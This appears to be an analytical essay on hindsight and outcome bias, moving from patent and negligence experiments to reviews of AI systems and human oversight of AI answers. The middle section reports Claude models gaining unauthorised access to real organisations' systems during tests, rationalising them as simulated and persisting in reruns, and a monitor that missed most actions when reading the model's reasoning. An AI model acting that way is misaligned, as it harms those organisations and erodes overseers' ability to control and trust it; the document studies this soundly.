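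Lunney and Johnson believe that fear of hindsight had made US courts much too lenient. From the 1940s to 1982, when patent owners lost infringement suits on appeal, obviousness was the reason about 65% of the time. By 2005 the share was below 5%, and after *KSR* it rose to nearly 20%. These figures show how strict the courts were in each period, but not which period judged inventions correctly.

### When is a difference a bias?

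Lunney and Johnson accept that Mandel's participants answered differently once they knew the solution, but deny that this proves a bias. Their first objection is to the wording. The foresight group judged whether *a* solution would be obvious, while the hindsight group judged whether *this* solution was. The foresight group therefore had to consider whether the problem had a solution at all, which might have made them less willing to say "obvious". Taken literally, however, the difference in wording should have had the opposite effect, because a skilled person is at least as likely to find some solution as to find one particular solution.

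Their complaint about information is harder to answer. Mandel's participants had a single page and no training in the field. At a real trial, the patent owner's lawyer describes the long hours and failed attempts, and the other side's lawyer argues that the prior art led almost inevitably to the invention. By the argument that hindsight is evidence, someone who has only a page may sensibly treat the invention as the best available clue to how hard the problem was.

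A solution can be some evidence that an invention was obvious, because it can reveal that nobody needed special knowledge to reach it, as with marks on a baseball. The mere fact that someone solved the problem is much weaker evidence. Someone made every invention that reaches a court, so this fact doesn't distinguish the obvious ones from the rest.

Lunney and Johnson mainly object that a bias is a departure from the correct answer, and Mandel had no correct answer to compare with. Perhaps the 76% who called the baseball obvious were closer to the truth than the 24%. As a rough guide, they use the outcomes of the real cases. Two judges thought the baseball obvious, while two other judges and a jury did not think it had been proven obvious. The judges in the fishing lure case also split two against two. Lunney and Johnson infer that a figure between 50 and 70% would be about right for both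 inventions, which is closer to the hindsight groups' figures.

They admit this is shaky because the rulings reflected the courts' existing views on hindsight. A more basic problem is that all those judges and jurors had seen the invention, so we can't tell from their votes how it would have looked to someone who hadn't. The baseball jury's verdict shows that, after a full trial, people who know a solution don't always call it obvious. But US law requires clear and convincing proof to overturn a patent, so the jurors could have thought the ball was probably obvious and still ruled for its owner.

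### The toothbrush experiment

Lunney and Johnson then ran their own experiment with students. The problem was to design an inexpensive toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss does and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush. Two groups repeated Mandel's comparison. A third group read about four possible solutions and learned that one of them was the real invention, but not which. The fourth group did the same after writing down their own idea for a solution.

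| What participants received besides the prior art and the problem | Share who said "obvious" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% |
| The actual solution | 70% |
| Four candidate solutions | 38% (for the actual solution) |
| Four candidates, after writing down their own idea | 58% (for the actual solution) |

The rise from 48 to 70% is statistically significant (p = 0.04), so two of Mandel's critics reproduced his basic result with a new invention. They describe both of these groups as judging whether "a solution" would be obvious. If that was the wording, the switch from "a" to "this" can't explain the rise. The 22-point rise was smaller than either gap in Mandel's first study.

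Lunney and Johnson put more weight on the other two groups. Members of the third group knew that the problem had been solved and had read the solution among the four, but their 38% did not differ significantly from the 48% in foresight (p = 0.42). Lunney and Johnson conclude that partial hindsight does not necessarily make an invention look more obvious. The fourth group's 58% did not differ significantly from the 70% in full hindsight (p = 0.30).

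They suggest that writing down an idea made these students approach the problem more as a skilled person would. On this view, laypeople overestimate how hard technical problems are because they can't see how the pieces of prior art fit together, and hindsight would make their judgments more accurate by correcting that error.

The groups were too small to support this. The third and fourth groups had 50 members each, and the published p-values are consistent with about that size for the other groups. If the foresight group also had 50, the 95% interval for the third group's result runs from 29 points below the foresight group's to 9 points above it. The fourth group's 58% is also not significantly different from the foresight group's 48% (p of about 0.42 on the same test). One could therefore argue equally well that writing down an idea first had removed much of the effect of hindsight. The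 only direct test of writing compares the third group's 38% with the fourth group's 58%, a difference Lunney and Johnson call weak (p = 0.07).

The order of the candidates causes further trouble. The actual solution always came second.

| Position in the list | Third group: "obvious" | Fourth group: "obvious" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 56% |
| Second (the actual solution) | 38% | 58% |
| Third | 16% | 18% |
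| Fourth | 6% | 48% |

In the third group, the share of participants who called a candidate obvious fell with each position down the list. The first candidate may have been the most obvious, or people may have been quick to say "obvious" to whatever they read first. Lunney and Johnson suspect the second and take it as a sign that Mandel's participants, too, were trying to give the "right" answer. But this explanation also casts doubt on their own 38%, which might have been far higher if the actual solution had been listed first. Rotating the order would have shown which explanation was correct. Participants called about one and a half of the four candidates obvious on average, so some may have been comparing the candidates with one another instead of judging each separately.

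The fourth group could have provided a more direct measure of how obvious the patented design was, at least to students. Of its 50 members, 37 wrote down an idea for a toothbrush before they saw any candidates, but Lunney and Johnson do not report how many came up with the patented design. The same count among dental engineers would have come close to the correct answer that Lunney and Johnson say Mandel lacked.

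Both sides are partly right. Seeing the solution made people more likely to call it obvious for the baseball, the lure and the toothbrush, so there is good evidence that the answer depends partly on whether people are asked before or after they see it. It is unknown how much of the increase is error, because the foresight groups may have said "not obvious" only because they couldn't think of a solution themselves. If laypeople do overestimate technical difficulty, hindsight would counter that error, but not necessarily by the right amount, since a correction that suits a toothbrush could be far too large for a fishing lure.

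### Patent examiners

Patent examiners have technical training and judge obviousness all the time, so they resemble experienced reviewers of AI systems more than mock jurors do. But they read the applicant's description first and use it to search for prior art. The European Patent Office's guidelines warn examiners about "ex post facto" analysis, because once someone has had a new idea, it is often possible to show how one might have reached it from something known by a series of apparently easy steps. The guidelines also note that whoever searched for the documents already knew the invention. An examiner has to ask whether a skilled person *would* have taken those steps, which is a stricter test than whether the person *could* have.

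To make these judgments more uniform, the office uses a "problem-solution approach" with three steps:

1. The examiner picks the closest prior art, which is the most promising starting point for reaching the invention.
2. The examiner works out what the invention achieves beyond that starting point and states this as a technical problem.
3. The examiner decides whether a skilled person who started there, with that problem, would have arrived at the invention.

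Only someone who knows the invention can carry out the first two steps. *A Plea for Less Hindsight in the Inventive Step Test* (2023), an article written mainly for judges of Europe's new Unified Patent Court, criticises the office for this. The law requires examiners to avoid hindsight, but the office regards some hindsight as necessary for an objective assessment.

The approach is defensible because an invention that is not obvious from the most helpful starting point is unlikely to be obvious from any other. Failing the test is less convincing evidence that an invention was obvious, because the inventor had to find the starting point without help.

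The wording of the problem can also give away part of the solution. Mandel's participants read that the inventor wanted to give a fishing lure a salty taste. Someone told only to make a better lure would have had to think of salt first. *Graham* contains a well-known case of this. Graham had rearranged the parts of a plough to reduce wear and breakage, and his lawyer argued that the new arrangement worked because the shank could flex along its whole length. The Supreme Court warned courts against hindsight in its judgment, but it also reasoned that anyone who knew the value of free flexing would immediately have seen what to do, and held the plough obvious. As Lunney and Johnson point out, the value of free flexing was the insight behind Graham's invention.

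No one seems to have published an experiment on hindsight bias in working patent examiners. 271 Patent Blog reported that examiners were slightly less prone to it than judges and juries, by 0.2 standard deviations. But that figure comes from Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis, where it applies to people familiar with a task of any kind, so it is at best a guess about examiners.

The remaining evidence is legal argument and court statistics. *Combating Hindsight Reconstruction in Patent Prosecution* argues that the examination system pressures US examiners to reject claims at the first examination, whatever their content, and that *KSR* removed applicants' main defence against hindsight. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't measure bias.

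In his 2016 article, Mandel collected recent rulings to see whether technical expertise protects against hindsight. The US Patent Office's appeal board, whose judges have technical training, found inventions non-obvious in 37 of 100 appeals against examiners who had called them obvious. The Federal Circuit, most of whose judges are not technical experts, did so in only 10% of 41 further appeals. This difference is consistent with experts being less biased. But when competitors challenged patents the office had already granted, the board found 79% of them obvious, compared with 42% in the district courts, which suggests that experts are more biased.

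The cases differed in too many ways for either comparison to settle the question. For instance, applicants choose which rejections to appeal, and a challenger needs stronger proof in court than before the board. Everyone who ruled had also seen the invention, so a bias they all shared would not show up as disagreement. The figures are better evidence that people apply the standard inconsistently, which was Mandel's main conclusion.

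### From patents to AI solutions

A reviewer who doubts that an AI system's solution is original will probably search for earlier work that contains its parts. She will often find some, because she can use the solution as a guide. This is a sound way to find out whether somebody had already published the whole solution. If she finds only the parts, in separate places, she has learned that a person could have combined them, but not that anyone would have.

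An evaluator can also give the answer away in how she states the problem. If she describes it as two write operations running in the wrong order, fixing it is routine work for a database engineer. But before the fix, people knew only that customer records sometimes disappeared.

Karshtedt proposes sorting the evidence on obviousness by time, which would suit AI reviews well. He separates evidence that existed before the patent application, independently of the invention, from evidence that appeared in response to the invention. For the database fault, the earlier evidence includes the log of failed attempts and any manual that recommends the check used in the fix. A colleague's remark that he would have found the fix by the weekend is later evidence. Good records may not be enough, since Mandel concluded that evidence such as other people's failures does not cure hindsight bias in patent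 cases.

The experimental results probably apply better to some AI solutions than to others. Mandel distinguishes inventions that are hard to think of but easy to make, such as Post-it notes, from those that are easy to wish for but hard to achieve, such as an HIV vaccine. He adds a third group, in which people know what to try but struggle to make it work, as with the long-lasting filament in Edison's light bulb. The baseball and the lure belong to the first group, as does a three-line fix. The work behind a long mathematical proof or a large program is easier to see, and the experiments did not test how hindsight affects judgments of such solutions.

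Lunney and Johnson count a decision under the legal test as correct if it gives inventors neither too much nor too little incentive. A company that wants to know what its AI system can do does not need to consider those incentives. It also does not have to answer yes or no, as a court must. It can record, for example, that two out of ten engineers who had not seen the fix found it in a day.

The company still has to define a skilled person. Perritt (2026) warns that generative AI threatens to make every invention legally obvious if the person of ordinary skill is assumed to have access to it. The same problem arises in a review, because a fix that would have taken most engineers weeks to find may be routine for an engineer who can ask the AI system that found it. To judge how much the system added, the company has to consider whether the fix would be routine for engineers without access to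 the system.

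## Does a known outcome distort judgments of risk and blame?

The engineer also has to record how risky it was to let an AI system work on a live database, and she knows that nothing went wrong. Most research on such judgments studies cases where something did go wrong and people have to decide whether anyone was to blame. Much of it uses mock jurors in negligence cases.

Under US law, a defendant is negligent only if they took less care than was reasonable given what they knew, or should have known, beforehand. The judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of an accident without the precaution and *L* is the loss it would cause. Jurors can often work out *B* and *L* from accounts and invoices, but they have to estimate *P* themselves, knowing that the accident happened.

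### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, designed a case in which *P* was the only number missing. Duluth had built a drawbridge that could trap ice and debris and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 each winter, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

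The 76 participants, all Stanford students, listened to a 30-minute recording by actors. The foresight group heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The hindsight group heard a trial. The city had not hired an operator, the river had flooded in the bridge's first winter, and a bakery was suing. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions, and the judge told jurors to estimate the risk from the information available when the city decided.

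A third group heard the trial with an added instruction from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that no flood had happened.

| Group | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Foresight | 24% |
| Hindsight | 58% |
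| Hindsight with the added instruction | 56% |

Most jurors blamed the city for a decision that three-quarters of the foresight group would have made too. The instruction made no significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect this was because jurors only had to listen to it, whereas participants in earlier, more successful experiments had to state reasons why other outcomes could have occurred. But the groups were small, and the 95% interval for the instruction's effect runs from a fall of 29 percentage points to a rise of 26, so the instruction could have helped a good deal without the experiment detecting it. Later appeals to jurors were more effective.

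The students also estimated the yearly chance of a flood. The averages Kamin and Rachlinski report for each verdict imply overall averages of about 9% in foresight and 13% in the two hindsight groups combined. Because the 10% threshold lay between these averages, a difference of four percentage points in estimated risk accompanied a difference of 33 points in verdicts. Some students may also have first decided whom to blame and then picked a number to match, and Kamin and Rachlinski concede that they cannot rule this out from their data.

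A rise from 9% to 13% could even reflect good reasoning about the river. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 3% or 15%, which averages 9%. A flood in the first winter is five times as likely if the higher figure is right, so her estimate should rise to 13%. But the judge had asked what the evidence supported when the city made its decision, and the foresight group had that same evidence. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the foresight group may have underestimated the danger. They argue that the law is supposed to judge defendants by how things reasonably looked beforehand, and that most of these jurors would still have found against a city that met this standard.

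Sanchirico argues that the accident in a real trial can also be evidence of what the defendant knew. The law review essay *Hindsight Evidence* similarly proposes that judges treat bad outcomes as a category of evidence, admitting or excluding them according to how informative and how prejudicial they are. The Duluth jurors had little need to infer what the city knew from the outcome, because they had heard the evidence the city could have acted on. An outside reviewer of an AI company has more need to make such inferences, since the company may know much more about its system than it has disclosed.

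### A therapist and a railroad

Older and more varied samples have given results similar to those from students listening to a recording, who may be unusual jurors. LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, recruited 297 community residents to read about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. Under a duty that followed from the well-known California case *Tarasoff*, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. In one version the patient became violent, in another he did not, and a third gave no outcome.

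Residents who read about violence were more likely to find the therapist negligent than those in the other two groups. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, even though the therapist had taken some precautions, such as alerting the police (Peters, 1999, *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*).

LaBine and LaBine suspect that the same thing happened in a real case, *Davis v. Lhim*. A psychiatric patient shot his mother when she tried to stop him firing a gun in his aunt's house. The only sign of any threat to her was a two-year-old emergency-room note that he kept threatening her for money. A Michigan court held that she was a foreseeable victim. Before the shooting, the note was one remark in a psychiatric file, but someone searching the file afterwards would notice it immediately, much as an investigator who knows how an AI system failed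 would notice one line in a log of thousands.

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, studied punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation to punish and deter reckless conduct. People eligible for jury service watched a video about a railroad that had a section of track with an official hazard warning. The foresight group decided whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains there. The hindsight group learned that an accident had followed and decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. The two groups differed sharply on nearly every measure, though the effects on liability were slightly smaller among participants asked to act as jurors than among those asked for their opinion as citizens.

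Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, report figures for citizens and for judges who considered the railroad case.

| | Foresight: against the railroad | Hindsight: against the railroad |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 33% | 67% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% |

These comparisons are less exact than the Duluth one because the two groups answered different questions. The foresight group decided whether a railroad should close a track for safety, while the hindsight group decided on punitive damages, which depend on recklessness. Recklessness is normally harder to establish than a need for more care, so this difference should have made the hindsight group more lenient. But some citizens may have wanted to punish the railroad for the harm it caused, whatever they thought of the earlier risk.

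### Judges and other professionals

The judges' figure rose by 10 percentage points and the citizens' by 34. The law professor Richard Lempert criticised the wording of the questions and the lack of group discussion. Hastie and Viscusi replied that neither could explain the gap between judges and citizens, because both groups had faced the same conditions. That answers part of the objection, but judges also know how high the legal bar for punitive damages is. A judge who thought the accident had been quite predictable might still have voted against punishment, so the smaller rise does not prove that hindsight affected the judges' view of the risk less than the citizens'.

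Hastie and Viscusi also cite a 2001 article by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich to support their view of judges, but its findings are less favorable to judges than the citation suggests. The three researchers tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment and found that hindsight bias significantly affected the judges' answers. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of the five errors, but not to hindsight bias.

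When 235 psychiatrists reviewed the files of patients whose doctors had released them from care, those who knew that a suicide or killing had followed rated the earlier risk as higher, but were not significantly more likely to say that the care had been substandard. They may have judged the care against a professional standard as well as their own sense of the danger. If so, hindsight should affect AI incident reviews less when reviewers compare conduct with a rule written beforehand than when they ask whether the danger was foreseeable.

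Peters warns against assuming that real juries behave like people in experiments, because trials have higher stakes, fuller evidence and group discussion. His caution is fair, as almost none of these experiments let participants deliberate. But Hastie and Viscusi cite research suggesting that group discussion is unlikely to remove a strong bias that most members share. This matters for AI incidents too, because everyone on a team investigating one will usually know how it ended.

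### Does worse harm bring more blame?

Severity legitimately matters under the Hand formula because a greater possible loss justifies more expensive precautions. People should therefore take more care when they can foresee more serious harm. However, only foreseeable harm should count, and the harm that actually occurs depends partly on luck.

Peters describes an experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthesiologists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. Judgments that the care had been appropriate fell by 31% when the injury was permanent, although the care described was the same. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) cites similar evidence from mock jurors, who considered the severity of an injury when deciding liability, although in theory it should affect only the amount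 of compensation.

Hastie, Schkade and Payne found no effect of severity on any of their measures when they told some participants that the railroad accident had caused $240,000 of damage and others that it had caused $24 million. Perhaps a sum of money affects judgments less than a permanent injury does, or perhaps any accident on the track was enough to convince participants that the railroad had been reckless. Peters calls the research on severity inconsistent, though he says that most studies link worse harm with more blame.

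### When nothing goes wrong

A good outcome can make a risky decision look better than it was, as it did for the heart operation in Baron and Hershey's experiment on outcome bias. Kamin and Rachlinski describe how students and adults called for jury service considered a man's lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Participants were less sympathetic to the man when the search had turned up damning evidence, although what the police find has no bearing on whether a search was legal.

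Near misses, in which people avoid disaster only by luck, have a similar effect. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of a spacecraft project who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. The mission succeeded in one version, failed because of the flaw in another, and in a third survived a problem caused by the flaw only because of the chance position of the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success. In a related experiment, people who knew that a Mars rover had survived earlier storms were much more willing to drive it through another, even though everyone was given the same probability of damage. In later work, near misses made people more careful if the description stressed how close the disaster had come.

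Becoming confident after a good outcome is harder to justify as sensible learning than becoming alarmed after a bad one. Suppose the AI system's chance of damaging the database on such a task is either 1% or 10%, and the engineer thinks these equally likely. If damage occurs, her probability that the risk is 10% should rise from 50% to 91%. If the task goes smoothly, it should fall only to 48%. She would need about 23 independent smooth tasks in a row to be 90% sure that the risk was 1%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare harm. An engineer who records "low risk" because one fix went well is relying on almost no evidence.

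### Judging a model that did not know the systems were real

In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Reviewers of these incidents know that the systems were real. To judge the models fairly, they have to estimate how strong the signs of this were for a model that had been told the opposite. The Duluth jurors similarly had to estimate the risk of a flood that they knew had happened.

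The legal experiments tested how people judge other people and organisations, so the claim that hindsight distorts such reviews is an inference from them. Anthropic's investigation did not test its reviewers, but it illustrates the difficulty and some ways to reduce it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own behavior. It described the models' belief that they were in a simulation as "arguably" reasonable and noted that such tests often include realistic details. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that verdict and added a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems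 were real.

Hindsight alone can't explain the harsher verdict, because the reviewers already knew in July that the systems were real. Anthropic says it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. A model's own account can make a reviewer too lenient, the opposite of the effect a bad outcome can have. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct most worried the company, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

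The September assessment supplemented reviewers' impressions of how strong the evidence had been with a test. Anthropic took separate copies of two of the models and showed them individual pieces of what the originals had seen, without the rest of the record. It asked the copies whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system, then compared their answers with what the originals had written in their reasoning at the time.

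| Model | Evidence the original described as real | Evidence the separate copies described as real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

The copies resemble a foresight group, since they judged the evidence without learning how the incident ended. But Fischhoff's foresight group read the same passage as the other participants, while the copies saw far less than the originals had. They judged each piece of evidence without the context of a test that was supposed to be a simulation. That context gave the originals a legitimate reason to be more sceptical, so part of each gap may not be bias. The originals were also not asked directly whether the evidence was real. Mythos 5 did not comment on this in 27% of cases, though in another 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation.

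Anthropic does not report how often the copies mistake a simulated system for a real one. If they called 20% of simulated evidence real, the 79% figure would suggest that the signs of reality were strong. If they called 70% of it real, those signs would have been very weak evidence, because a good simulation would have produced nearly as many. A fairer comparison would give copies the full record up to a given point and include some runs in which the systems were simulated.

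### Running the decision again

We can't rerun the Duluth committee's decision, but Anthropic could do something close to that with its models by restarting them partway through the record, sometimes after editing the evidence. When it restarted Mythos 5 just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding signs that the systems were real led the model to acknowledge that possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of reruns whether the added signs suggested a real system, suggested a simulation or were absent. It abandoned its original route completely only when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was live, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to continue.

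This is better evidence of recklessness than a reviewer's opinion that the model should have known. The reviewer doesn't have to estimate how convincing the original signs were, because making them much stronger hardly changed what the model did. Anthropic acknowledges that the method has weaknesses. The reruns began in the middle of a task, after the model had started down a questionable path, and another model supplied some of the responses it received.

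Anthropic also paused the record of Mythos 5's actions at many points and asked the model whether those actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share later fell to almost zero, including at the point where the plan succeeded. The answers varied with the wording of the question, but the model gave them without information about the outcome, which every reviewer now has.

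The reruns also corrected an overly favourable judgment. In July, Anthropic said that its internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognised a real company, citing this as one reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in more of them, but the original run now looks lucky. In July, Anthropic had treated one good outcome as a sign of good judgment, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did with the spacecraft manager.

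Judging the decisions people made before the incidents requires the same care. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic compared a version that had practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries with one that had not. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake that stemmed from imperfect information. Later experiments suggest the tasks would have helped. Whether the choice was careless at the time is a separate question that depends on how much weight a small, uncertain warning deserved, given the harm such a model could do.

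Reviewers may also be misled by which runs they see. Hastie and Viscusi observe that a jury learns about one event, not the range of similar hazards. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. In most such tests, a model that treats its surroundings as simulated is correct, and Anthropic suspects that training in many simulated environments has made its models too quick to assume this. A reviewer who reads only the harmful runs won't see the runs in which that assumption was correct.

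METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If companies judge seriousness by the harm done, they will closely examine the runs that caused harm and overlook others in which a model took the same risk but happened not to affect anything real.

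## What happens when people check an AI whose answer they have already seen?

The engineer could run the AI system's fix and see whether customer records stopped disappearing. People who review a legal argument or a medical diagnosis often have no such test. They have to use the AI's explanation and whatever else they can find to decide whether it is right, usually after reading its answer. Several recent experiments put people in this position and measured how readily they accepted the answer. The experiments didn't measure how easy or original people thought the answer was, but they are the closest evidence available on how people review AI answers.

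### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with OpenAI models from 2023, which were much weaker than today's. In the first, each of 192 participants received four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

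Participants first chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. They then questioned the model freely, without using other sources, and revised their estimate. Half of them had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Half also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model later helped another AI system answer similar questions, but this made no significant difference.

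Before talking to the model, participants answered 55% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they answered 71% correctly, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

The conversations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, participants multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. But they also typically became more confident in the model's wrong answers, and they ended up correct in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong.

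Reading arguments for both answers made participants more cautious. They multiplied the odds on the model's answer by about 2.9, while those who hadn't read the arguments multiplied them by 5. Someone who has no idea what the answer is and learns that a source is right 75% of the time should multiply the odds by 3. Participants didn't know the exact figure, and they could learn more from the conversation, but those who hadn't read both arguments seem to have trusted the model more than its record justified.

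When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001), with no matching loss when it was right. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so if the whole gain came from those, accuracy on them rose by about 16 percentage points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

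Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which participants overcame a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so there was little to overcome. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. Looking for contradictions may stop working as models improve, because a model can be wrong or deceptive without contradicting itself.

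### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

The second experiment gave people better conditions for checking. The 106 participants were freelancers who had done well on a shorter version of the task, and they answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read the AI's answer and reasoning, estimated again, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received a list, written by the same AI model, of things to look up to help check its answer.

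| What participants used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| The AI's answer, its research guidance and online research | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| For comparison: accepting the AI's answer every time | 75% |

The 106 participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer, even though they did about 1,700 hours of research, assuming everyone used the full 20 minutes.

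Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for those. This happened even among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims, even though an answer can contain several true statements and still be wrong.

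Another possible explanation is that, on the questions the AI got wrong, the information easiest to find online also points to the wrong answer. In that case, people who had never seen the AI's answer would have become more confident in it too. Ruling this out would require comparing researchers who saw the AI's answer with those who didn't on those questions. The ten people who worked without AI are too few for that, but their scores varied much more than those in the main experiment. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have made good and bad researchers score more alike, as it would if most of them ended up accepting it.

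The AI's research guidance did not help, and among the first 67 participants it slightly reduced accuracy, from 74% to 72%. Experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. In one question, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single word, so the AI's first two suggestions, to look up each alternative, were sensible. The next two concerned phrases that appeared in both sentences, so looking them up could not show which sentence was better. But it could confirm that the AI had translated those phrases correctly, and so make its answer seem more reliable.

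Participants who received the guidance became less confident than the others in the AI's right answers, but not in its wrong ones. The guidance therefore reduced justified trust without helping people find more mistakes. It may also have taken up time and attention they could have used to follow their own ideas.

### An earlier success

In a more encouraging study from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people talk to a language model before answering factual questions on many subjects and questions about a long text. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. The researchers thought it helped that participants cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts.

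Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a pattern that fits this explanation poorly. On the factual questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The number of messages made no significant difference on the questions about a text.

Participants may have answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This can work well without any skill at judging the model's reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that a person knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answer to the rest, and that the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they will score 72%, which is 12 points better than the model alone. If the model is right 95%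 of the time, they will score 96.5%, which is only 1.5 points better. The success of 2022 may therefore not carry over to stronger models.

The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But its results are consistent with the first of the two newer experiments, in which people knew little about the topics and did worse than the model alone.

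### Knowing which answer the model prefers

Researchers who study scalable oversight often compare debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy for this comparison. Its judges answered questions about a story that only the advisers could read, and the adviser in a consultancy had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In consultancies, advisers who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With AI advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, partly because the AI systems of that time argued badly for wrong answers.

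*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a kind of consultancy. In the 2023 experiment, the adviser was as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one, so judges could learn nothing from which side it took and had to rely on what it said. In ordinary use, however, a model defends the answer it prefers, an arrangement researchers call open consultancy. If the model is usually right, its preference is strong evidence for the answer even if its argument is poor.

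Suppose a judge has no view of her own and knows that the model is right 75% of the time. She should start with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of its answer and reject it only if the evidence against it outweighs those odds. If the model is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1. A judge in a debate who doesn't know which answer the model prefers starts at even odds, so a good argument can persuade her either way.

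Knowing which answer the model chose tends to make a judge more accurate but less useful as a check. If she accepts nearly all of a strong model's answers, she will seldom be wrong, but she will miss most of its mistakes. A company that trains the model on her verdicts will reward those mistakes. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight, and the results for questions the model got wrong matter a great deal.

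A judge can be influenced by a model's answer without seeing it, if she can guess what it would be. Recchia and colleagues call this an "implicit consultancy effect". For example, someone investigating whether a model is telling the truth about its goals knows that it will claim to be well behaved. If the model is usually reliable and her employer hopes for a good result, she may lean towards believing it before she looks at any evidence.

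*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested more directly what happens when people see the AI's verdict. Raters judged sentences with different kinds of AI help. When they saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they did worse on the sentences it had got wrong than they did without help. They did no worse when they saw only the evidence, a search tool or a debate. But raters who saw the verdict and the reasoning were the least likely to reject the AI's correct verdicts, so hiding the verdict has a drawback.

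Two newer studies recorded people's opinions before and after a debate or a consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Its human experiments had 507 participants in total, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

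| Claims and judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
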